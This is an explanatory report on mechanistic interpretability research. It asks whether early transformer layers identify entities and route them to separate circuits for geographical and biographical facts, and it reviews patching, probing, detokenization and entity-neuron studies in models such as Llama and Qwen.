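# Do early transformer layers identify entities and route them to separate circuits for geographical and biographical facts?

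## How a language model answers a factual question

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Most current models that generate text are decoder-only transformers, which are neural networks that process text from left to right through a stack of similar layers. Their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, encode many facts. For example, after "The capital of Canada is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Ottawa". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, have spent several years trying to work out where such facts are stored and how a model retrieves them.

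They usually break a fact into three parts. In "the capital of Canada is Ottawa", Canada is the subject, capital-of is the relation and Ottawa is the attribute. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call the third part the object, but the idea is the same. A geographical fact is one whose relation concerns a place, such as a country's capital. A biographical fact is one whose relation concerns a person's life, and it stays biographical even when the answer is a place, so the missing attribute in "Marie Curie was born in" belongs to a biographical fact although Warsaw is a city. (That prompt has a wrinkle: "1867" continues it as well as "Warsaw" does. Experimenters have to word their prompts so that only one relation fits.)

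### From tokens to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units it reads. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". No single fragment identifies him, and the model has read the whole name only when it reaches the last one. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in Meta's Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers.

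Each token position carries one running vector, called the residual stream. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads the stream and adds two results to it, one from the layer's attention heads and one from its MLP. Layer 20 can therefore still read a vector that layer 2 wrote, unless a component in between cancels it. The early layers are roughly the first quarter of a model, the middle layers the next half and the late layers the last quarter. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B, these are layers 1 to 8, 9 to 24 and 25 to 32.

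An attention head copies information from one position to another. At a given position, the head computes a weight for every position it may read, takes a weighted sum of transformed versions of their states, and adds the result to its own position's stream. Separate parts of the head's parameters determine which positions it reads and what it copies from them. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so if the model outputs "Ottawa" after "is", one or more heads must have carried information about Canada to "is".

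Attention heads can only carry information forward, because the causal mask limits each position to reading from itself and earlier positions. In "The capital of Canada is", the words "The capital of" precede the subject, so the state at "Canada" can already reflect the relation being asked about. In "Marie Curie was born in", the subject comes first, so in every layer the state at "Curie" is the same as it would be in "Marie Curie married" or "Marie Curie worked as". The relation can affect the computation only from "was" onwards.

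To produce an answer, the model multiplies the final-layer state at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because components only add to the stream, the logit for "Ottawa" is the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the original token vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the stream. Many components that each slightly favour "Ottawa" can therefore produce that answer together, even if no single component contains it.

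### MLP neurons as a key-value memory

The MLP, or feed-forward block, is the other half of each layer. It works on one position at a time and moves nothing between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the state of the residual stream at one position, and i indexes the neurons. Each neuron's key, the vector kᵢ, represents an input pattern, and the product x · kᵢ measures how strongly the state matches it. The function f reduces poor matches to zero or nearly zero and lets good ones through, giving the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its value, the vector vᵢ, to the stream, scaled by that activation. A hypothetical neuron might have a key that matches the state at "Canada" and a value that raises the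 score of "Ottawa". Another might match only when the state also contains information from "capital of".

Geva, Schuster and their co-authors sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each sampled neuron. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts that end in the same word. In layers 10 to 16 they were more often topics, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

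The values were harder to interpret. In layers 1 to 10, the word that a neuron's value favoured most almost never matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

That model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal states into simpler features.) The formula does not imply one neuron per fact, though. In the 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its neurons favoured individually. Ferrando and his co-authors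 point out that many neurons also respond to several apparently unrelated patterns. Meng and his co-authors treat the whole list of activations in a layer as the key, so a geographical fact, for example, would belong to a combination of neurons and not to a single "geography neuron".

### Tools for reading the state and tools for changing it

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the field's techniques into observational ones, which read a model's internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change the state and measure the effect on the output. Linear probes, the logit lens and direct logit attribution are observational, while ablation and activation patching are interventional.

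A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as a person's birth year, from the vectors at one layer and position. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Success on examples outside the training set shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that any later part of the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task on its own, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on scrambled labels.

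The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the model had to answer early. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' demonstrations, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens detects only what resembles an output word, and its readings are correlational, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. It also tends to fail in the early layers, which limits its use for questions about them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lack of an interpretable reading at layer 5 is therefore very weak evidence that the layer contains nothing.

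Direct logit attribution uses the sum described above to compute how much one component's output alone adds to the logit of "Ottawa" or, better, to the gap between the logits of "Ottawa" and a rival such as "Toronto". This identifies the components that contribute directly to the answer. A component that only prepares the state for later components can score near zero and still be essential, and an early layer that routes entities to later circuits would be such a component.

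Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then check what the model can no longer do. A large drop in performance suggests that the behaviour depends on the component. But zeroing can push the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, so part of the drop may be general disruption. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components may compensate for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components that become active when the usual ones fail, and cites a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

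Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Canada is", then repeat one run with a single internal state copied from the other. If copying a Canada state into the France run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Ottawa", that state was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. If copying a France state into the Canada run stops the model from answering "Ottawa", the state it replaced was necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results, so it matters which one researchers used. A finer version, path patching, passes the copied state to only one chosen later component. Researchers use it to trace a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

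Patching results depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject stays fixed, so patching locates the components that select which attribute the model outputs. Swapping one political leader for another in "is the leader of" would miss any component that handles country answers in general, because both runs use it in the same way. Similarly, if a circuit for geographical facts exists, prompts about Canada and France both use it, so patching between them will not reveal it.

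### Information that is present and information that the model uses

In practice, there is a large gap between reading a fact from a model's state and changing the model's answer by editing that state. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B prompts similar to the Marie Curie one, each with a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They fitted an ordinary regression probe for birth year on 8,000 prompts, using the layer 8 state at the last token of the name. Then they paired people, such as one born in the 1920s with one born in the 1980s, and copied the second person's value along the probe's direction into the first person's run. If the model used that direction for birth year, the predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s.

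The predicted decade did not move. The mean squared error between the predicted and intended decades was 13.7, a typical miss of about 37 years, which was the same as with no intervention. The problem was how the probe was fitted. Ordinary regression can put enormous weight on directions along which the states hardly vary, because chance correlations with birth year in those directions help it fit the sample. The probe's error was only 0.07, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average, but it was measured on the same 8,000 prompts that the researchers used to fit the probe. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, fitted the sample less well but steered the model far better, cutting the intervention error to 7.1. So the model does use birth-year information at that site. The first probe had found other directions that happened to correlate with this information, which could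 not be seen from its fit to the sample.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split between what a probe can detect and what the model uses. They studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under instructions to answer falsely. They broke the layer-20 state into features with a sparse autoencoder and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from recalling a capital, so the percentages may not carry over. But even if a probe can detect from an early layer that a question is about a place, researchers still have to intervene on the model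 to find out whether it uses that information.

This report examines the claim that a transformer's early layers identify the entity a prompt is about and the information requested about it, and that this result determines which specialised circuit in the middle layers supplies the answer. According to the claim, geographical and biographical facts have separate circuits.

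## What the routing claim says, and what else could explain the same behaviour

The claim combines four premises:

1. Early layers identify the entity that the prompt is about.
2. Early layers also register what the prompt asks about that entity.
3. The middle layers contain one circuit for geographical facts and a separate circuit for biographical facts.
4. The state that the early layers produce determines which of the two circuits contributes to the answer.

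The routing claim is a hypothesis that combines four ideas. Researchers have studied each one, but no published paper appears to test all four together. The ideas can also be partly true. For instance, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off certain neurons made the model worse at facts with a particular relation. But some of these neurons served several relations, including ones that have little to do with each other. A model like that has specialised parts but not cleanly separate circuits.

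### Why routing does not follow from the other premises

The first three premises can all hold in a model that does no routing. Suppose a model identifies Marie Curie, detects that the prompt is about her birthplace, and has separate geographical and biographical circuits. Both circuits could still run on every prompt. The geographical circuit might raise the scores of "France" and "Poland", the biographical one might raise "Warsaw" and "physicist", and some other component might raise the names of cities because of the words "born in". "Warsaw" would then have the highest total score. The early layers would supply input to both circuits without choosing between them.

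Finding an early signal that changes the model's behaviour when researchers manipulate it would also not establish routing. The nearest published case of entity recognition acting as a switch is in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which describes sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that distinguish entities the model knows facts about from those it does not. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model refuse almost every question, whatever the type of entity.

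Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced this effect and then looked at how hard the push had been. The original method added a vector roughly twice as long as the residual stream's own state. When Che and Li instead set the feature, which sits in layer 15, to values that it takes on ordinary prompts, the model hardly declined more often than before. So the feature tracks whether the model knows an entity, and a violent enough push on it causes refusals, but the model seems to make little use of it when it decides whether to answer. (The feature may still do some other job.)

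*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a starker mismatch. A direction at layer 25 perfectly separated invented entities, such as a country called Norlandia, from real ones, but it lowered the scores of refusal words and pushed the model towards making something up rather than declining.

### A definition of routing

Interpretability papers use the word "route" loosely. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, writes that attention heads route information between tokens, which is true of every transformer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, trace two routes by which a year in the prompt affects the answer, and specify that they mean paths for information and not separate sets of components. The claim at issue needs something stronger:

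**An early state routes a fact if changing only the category information in that state, with the entity's identity held fixed, changes which circuit contributes to the answer.**

Suppose the early state consists of an identity part e and a category part c. Let G(e, c) be what the geographical circuit adds to the output scores and B(e, c) what the biographical circuit adds. If the model routes, switching c from biographical to geographical while keeping e at Marie Curie should shrink B and enlarge G. Patching between Canada and France cannot test this because it changes only e, and patching a Canada state into a prompt about Marie Curie cannot test it either because it changes both e and c.

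The definition assumes that researchers can separate e from c, which may be hard. Being a person is arguably part of what makes Marie Curie the entity she is, and a model need not store "person" separately from everything else about her. The category of the question is easier to vary on its own. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the last-position state from a prompt about the language of France and copied it into a prompt about the capital of France. In Llama-3-8B, layer 10 of 32 was the first at which such swaps produced the new relation's answer (here "French") in more than 40% of cases. As a control, Agarwal used donor prompts about a different entity, such as the language of Japan. At each of four models' best layers, the patch transferred the relation without the entity in 79% to 86% of cases, giving "French", while at most 11% of answers copied "Japanese".

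This is the right kind of intervention, but Agarwal measured which answer came out, not which components produced it. The same heads and neurons could produce "Paris" in one case and "French" in the other. A test of routing would have to make a similar swap in the early layers and then measure G and B.

The size of the edit matters too, as the unknown-entity feature shows. Che and Li copy only values that occur on real prompts, and express the effect as a fraction of the natural difference between two prompts:

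share = (behaviour after copying − behaviour before copying) / (natural difference in behaviour)

For the routing claim, the behaviour would be the gap between G and B. A share of 1 would mean that the category information accounts for the whole difference in which circuit contributes, and a share of 0 would mean that it accounts for none. Che and Li test both installing the value where it is missing and removing it where it is present, and the two tests can give different results. They tested a general known-versus-unknown direction at layer 15 in two models. Installing it had a strong effect in Llama 3.1 8B and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma 2 2B removal worked better than installation.

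Mixture-of-experts models contain a trained router that explicitly chooses which experts process each token. An ordinary transformer has no separate router, so any routing would have to emerge from the same attention heads and neurons that do the rest of the computation.

### Three rival mechanisms

The same behaviour could also come from additive combination, in which every pathway runs and the model sums their scores for each possible answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) sets three conditions for this: several components must independently raise the score of the right answer, they must differ in which other words they raise, and their outputs must reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some components alone would favour a different word. Its toy example is a model that judges whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds a point if the number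 is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the model answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. Only multiples of 6 pass, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6 or controls the other.

In **lookup by matching**, a neuron fires because the pattern in its key is present, without a separate switch. In Beckmann's idealised example, an attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP combines the two into a single Michael Jordan feature, and the weights attached to that feature add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the residual stream. From outside, this can look just like routing. Neurons that store facts about people will be active on prompts about people and inactive on prompts about countries, because their keys match people.

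The boundary between matching and routing can be blurry. If the state is the sum of an identity part e and a category part c, then a neuron with key k responds to e · k + c · k. Take a made-up neuron that fires when this total exceeds 1. If identity alone contributes 1.3, the neuron fires whatever the category, which is plain lookup. If identity contributes 0.8 and category 0.5, the neuron needs both. If every neuron in the geographical circuit depended on the same category signal in this way, removing that signal would silence the whole circuit for every country, so the signal would act as a switch. A convincing case for routing therefore has to show that one category signal has the same effect across many entities, because an effect for one entity could come from the particular patterns that its own neurons match.

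Geva and colleagues propose that early layers load many attributes of the entity into the state at its last token. In their account, information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, where attention heads use it to extract the requested attribute. The model therefore selects among attributes it has already loaded, after the early layers have finished.

This account can also overlap with routing. Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads whose attention to the subject depends on the question. One, in layer 17 of the 32-layer Pythia-2.8b, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, so the relation partly determines whether that head contributes. But the head does this from the last position and in a middle layer, and the few such heads they found are all concerned with country attributes.

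*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish summing from gating. Two components form an AND gate if the component they feed affects the output only when both are present, an OR gate if either one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes its own amount. Corrupting parts of a normal run reveals all the AND and ADDER connections, while restoring parts of a corrupted run reveals all the OR and ADDER connections. Connections that appear only under corruption therefore belong to AND gates. Additive combination predicts ADDER gates, while routing predicts AND gates with category as one input and content as the other. But a neuron that fires only for "Canada" together with "capital of" is also an AND gate, so finding one would be evidence against pure addition but wouldn't establish routing.

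### A worked example: the Colosseum

The difference between routing and addition is easiest to see in the pathway that isn't needed to answer the question. This example uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" and invented numbers. Because the Colosseum has no biography, the example has a country pathway and a city pathway instead of geographical and biographical circuits.

| What each pathway adds to the logits | Italy | Rome | Spain |
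|---|---|---|---|
| Country pathway: reads the Colosseum's country | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| City pathway: reads the Colosseum's city (off-topic) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation pathway: reads "country of" and raises all countries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total under addition (all three run)** | **6** | **3** | **3** |
| **Total under routing (city pathway closed)** | **6** | **0** | **3** |

If "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" were the only words in the vocabulary, "Italy" would have a probability of 91% under addition and 95% under routing. The model would answer correctly either way, so its accuracy reveals almost nothing about the mechanism. The probability of "Rome" is more informative. Under addition, it equals that of "Spain", because the city pathway runs even though no city was requested. Under routing, that pathway contributes nothing to "Rome".

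The two mechanisms would also produce different results when researchers intervene. If they ablate the city pathway, "Rome" loses 3 points under addition, while nothing changes under routing. If they instead replace "country" with "city" in the prompt, the city pathway's contribution to "Rome" stays at 3 points under addition but rises from 0 to 3 under routing.

On this prompt, Chughtai and colleagues found that a real model, Pythia-2.8b, ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, which is roughly the order addition would suggest. One prompt is weak evidence, though, especially because Italy and Rome are so closely associated that a component that raises one may raise the other as a side effect.

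Even if "Rome" had received no boost, that would not establish routing, because the other two explanations can also predict this result. A neuron that needs both "Colosseum" and "city" would not activate on this prompt. A late head that selects countries could extract "Italy" from the loaded attributes without extracting "Rome". To distinguish these explanations from routing, researchers would have to change the early category information and see whether the pathways change in response.

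### What word order allows

In "Marie Curie was born in", the causal mask prevents the state at "Curie" from depending on the later words, which specify the relation. At that position, the early layers can therefore classify Curie only by what she is, for instance a person or a scientist, and cannot route her to a birthplace circuit rather than an occupation circuit. Later positions can encode the relation, but they must get Curie's identity through attention.

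In "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", the relation comes before the name, so the model's state at "Curie" can include "birthplace". Early layers could in principle use this to route the name's representation to one circuit. At the name, a model could therefore route by entity type in either word order, but by relation only when the relation comes first.

Models can answer whether the prompt gives the relation before or after the name. When the name comes first, they must select the right fact after reading it, and the same mechanism would work for relation-first prompts. Relation-based routing at the name is therefore unnecessary, though a model might still learn it as an extra method. Transformers do seem to contain a lot of duplication. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set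 of layers that must process an entity before the model can produce the right attribute. For 80% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B, they found a second, different set that also worked. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation.

There is good evidence that words before a name can change the state at that name in ways that affect the model's answer. Niwa and colleagues gave four models prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They took the state at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year and copied it into the same prompt with another year. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second year's, most strongly in the middle layers. For Ronaldo, that would mean a shift between Real Madrid and Juventus.

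A further test by Niwa and colleagues counts against reading this result as routing by context. They estimated a general signal for each year from other subjects and added that instead, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of what the year changed was specific to the subject, as if the model had already begun to compute which club Ronaldo played for in 2010. That looks more like a change of content than a general-purpose switch. A year is also not a relation, so "birthplace" might behave differently.

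Direct comparisons of the two word orders are inconclusive. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found that information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers whether the subject or the relation came first. Blocking attention to the relation words impaired predictions more, and over a wider range of layers, when those words came first, but they attribute this to the models' heavy reliance on the first token of the prompt. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that relations still took effect before subjects in relation-first prompts, though the gap between them was less obvious. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong effect of order, but had few subject-first prompts. None of the three studies tested whether a relation that comes before the name selects a circuit at the name's position.

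### Three readings of "geographical versus biographical"

The category split could refer to the type of subject, the relation, or the type of answer. The definitions given at the outset go by the relation, but a network trained to predict text has no reason to respect them. On many facts, the three readings agree. On others they come apart:

| Fact | Type of subject | Relation | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
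| Canada's capital is Ottawa | place | geographical | place |
| Marie Curie's occupation was physicist | person | biographical | occupation |
| Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw | person | biographical | place |
| The Republic of Turkey's founder was Atatürk | place | unclear | person |

An experiment that compares only capitals with occupations cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. Neurons that are active for capitals and inactive for occupations might store facts about countries, respond to geographical questions, or raise the scores of place names. Testing birthplaces helps because the subject is a person but the answer is a place. If ablating the neurons also stops the model from producing "Warsaw" for Marie Curie, they probably help produce place names as answers. If the model still produces "Warsaw", the type of subject or the relation is the better explanation.

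Facts about who founded a country are harder to classify, because the routing claim doesn't determine which circuit should handle them. In the case of Turkey, the subject is a place but the answer, Atatürk, is a person. The relation doesn't determine the category either, because founding a republic is both an event in Atatürk's life and a fact about Turkey.

Word order favours the subject reading, because the type of subject is the only one of the three categories that the early layers can always use at the name. But under that reading, Marie Curie's birthplace and occupation would go to the same circuit, and so would Turkey's capital and its founder. Advocates of separate circuits for different kinds of fact may not want that result. The model might also divide facts into quite different categories. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head in layer 17 that extracts countries,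 cities and currencies, and another in layer 22 that extracts basketball and no other sport.

Ambiguous names are a problem even for the subject reading. When a prompt begins with "Washington", the hidden state at that token is the same whether the next words are "was born in" or "is a state in", so early layers at that position cannot distinguish the president from the state or the city. They would have to leave both circuits open, or favour the more common meaning and let later positions correct any mistake. "George Washington" avoids this because "George" comes before "Washington".

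Even then, the other meaning may not disappear. Chughtai and colleagues passed the state at the end of "Michael Jordan" through another layer-17 head that normally extracts countries. Its top outputs were "Jordan" and "Nile", although "Michael" should have ruled out the country. They had fixed the head's attention fully on the name, so the result shows what the head would write if it attended only to the name, not how much it contributes on an ordinary prompt. The output may also have come from the token "Jordan" itself, whose original vector can persist in the residual stream. Either way, information for the wrong category was still present halfway through the model, where a country pathway could read it.

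## How early layers identify the entity

There is good evidence that early layers identify entities, at least well-known ones with distinctive names. The model first has to assemble the name from its fragments, a step researchers call detokenization. For "Pietro Mennea", the hidden state at the final fragment, "nea", has to come to represent the whole person.

### Assembling a name from its fragments

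Early evidence for detokenization was indirect. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to read the current token and its neighbours from the state at each position. At the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, even for the current token. It did not fall this way at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it builds a representation of the whole name. However, the drop does not reliably identify individual names. When they used it to pick out sequences in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of those found in Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% in Llama-3-8B.

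In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last token's state could represent the whole word. They inserted that state into a new prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7B, the model reproduced all the fragments of the original word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of multi-token words, no layer's state worked.

The clearest account of the mechanism comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, which gave them the state for the intact word as a reference. The split "po" + "or" produces a state close to the normal one for "poor", while "err" + "or" produces a poor match for "error". Both splits end in the same token, so the difference must reach "or" through attention. Copying the attention output of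 layer 1 from the first run into the second closed 53% of the gap to "poor". (They count layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

They then reversed the design with pairs such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", which share their first fragment. Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

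Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested. In Llama-2-7B, the state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words. Models that encode word order in an older way needed 5 to 10 layers.

They also scaled the MLP's output up and down, and the match to the intact word changed smoothly. They conclude that the MLP does not look words up as discrete entries. That conclusion seems premature, because gradually scaling an output would probably have a gradual effect however the MLP produced it.

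Their method cannot cover names like Mennea's, which have no single-token version to compare with. The evidence on names comes from elsewhere.

### How a model recognises "Michael Jordan"

In a series of posts called *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Pythia-2.8b which of three sports various athletes played. They found that they could remove most of the early layers' computation for two-token names. In the reduced model, attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copied the first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 converted the combination into a state from which a linear probe could read the sport. This model was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes. They call this state a multi-token embedding, meaning a vector at the last token of a name that represents the whole entity, much as a token's own vector represents a single word.

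The MLPs are needed because a model has to respond to the combination of first and last name to work out an athlete's sport. Adding up what it associates with each name separately isn't enough. For example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, and the token vectors of their names have the same total as those of the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A neuron that adds its inputs and fires for both real players must therefore also fire for at least one of the invented ones.

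Google DeepMind tested two simple ideas about how the MLPs do this. The first is that individual neurons detect the pair of tokens and output every fact the model stores about the athlete. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team ablated each neuron in layers 2 to 6 in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.

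The second idea is that the first few MLPs give each name an arbitrary code, unlike that of any other name, and later MLPs look up the facts associated with that code. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones from the start, which an arbitrary code would not explain. A weaker version, in which the two stages overlap, may still be right. The team found no simpler structure and recommended treating the early MLPs as a black box.

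One neuron in layer 5 had a recognisable function. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, though it also fired on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links". Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. So early neurons can group entities by category. But this neuron adds information about baseball to the model's state, and the experiments provide no evidence that it selects which later circuit will run.

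In the same series, Google DeepMind also tested how much of the prompt early layers take into account. They compared the state at a token in ordinary text with the state at the same token when the model saw only the last five tokens. The two states were much more alike in the early layers, and the similarity fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers. Early layers therefore work mostly, but not exclusively, with nearby text.

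A question that comes long before the name probably has little influence on the early state at that name. But in "The birthplace of Marie Curie", the relation is only two words before the name, close enough for early layers to use it. The team found that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" barely changed the state, but "Mr" doesn't specify a relation and adds almost no information about Jordan.

### One name for two entities, two names for one

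Identifying an entity is harder than recognising a familiar string, because "Georgia" can be a country or a US state, and one basketball team can be called both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether hidden states for the same entity cluster together, apart from those for other entities. For ambiguous names in Llama-2-7B, the clustering score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, out of a perfect 1. States for the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 but had separated by layer 8. Across five models, separation was best about a fifth of the way through the layers.

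This is consistent with the earlier point that a model can't resolve "Washington" at the start of a prompt. Sakata and colleagues gave the model every sentence twice and took the state from the second copy, after the model had already processed the disambiguating words. Their result shows that early layers can use disambiguating context when it comes before the name. They also compressed the states with a method fitted to separate the labelled entities, so the scores measure what can be extracted from the states, not how the model uses them.

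A patching test partly fills that gap. Sakata and colleagues inserted the state of a name such as "San Diego" into a prompt that asked Llama-2-13B which of two entities it referred to. With states from layer 4, the best early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Identification was worse when an entity's names had little in common. For Saski Baskonia, the score in Llama-2-7B was only 0.5. Sakata and colleagues also asked when organisations were founded or where they had their headquarters, using different names for the same organisation. Llama-2-7B's answers agreed across an organisation's names 71% of the time for the 20 organisations with very similar names and 39% of the time for the 20 with very different names. If the routing claim is right, a model could route the same entity differently depending on which name the prompt uses.

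### Neurons that respond to a single entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report the most striking evidence for early identification. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to a particular entity. The term echoes the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The search covered 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata.

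To find a cell, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation a using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 unrelated prompts, then scored the neuron on how strongly and how consistently it responded:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

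The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has z-values of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts about Trump, and another has 2, 10 and 18. Both average 10, but the first scores about 122 and the second about 15. The neuron with the highest score in the model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered every layer. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same layer 2 neuron, and "Paris" had the same top neuron in several scripts. These results are hard to explain if the neurons respond only to particular strings.

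Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these cells. They multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3 and measured recall of facts about him, on a scale anchored to the model's guesses when an unfamiliar name replaces his. Recall fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, suppression was specific to the entity for 131 of the 200 cells. This intervention is stronger than ordinary ablation because it reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it. It shows that the cell can affect recall, but not how much recall would fall if the cell were removed.

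In the opposite test, the researchers replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the state at X to an average over entities. They then set a single cell to a value based on prompts that did contain the name. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, activating the right cell put the first token of the correct answer among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% both with another entity's cell and with the average state alone. The results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, from settings that went up to 200 times the cell's normal difference from the average. But another entity's cell did no better than the average state alone, so strongly activating just any entity's cell is not enough.

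Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities from that group that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injection column allows up to five neurons per entity, though in Qwen2.5-7B one neuron nearly always worked as well as five. The top neurons in the four other families were also generally deeper and more spread out. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned version kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so the pattern survives further training, but it may still be largely specific to the Qwen family.

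### What entity cells imply for routing

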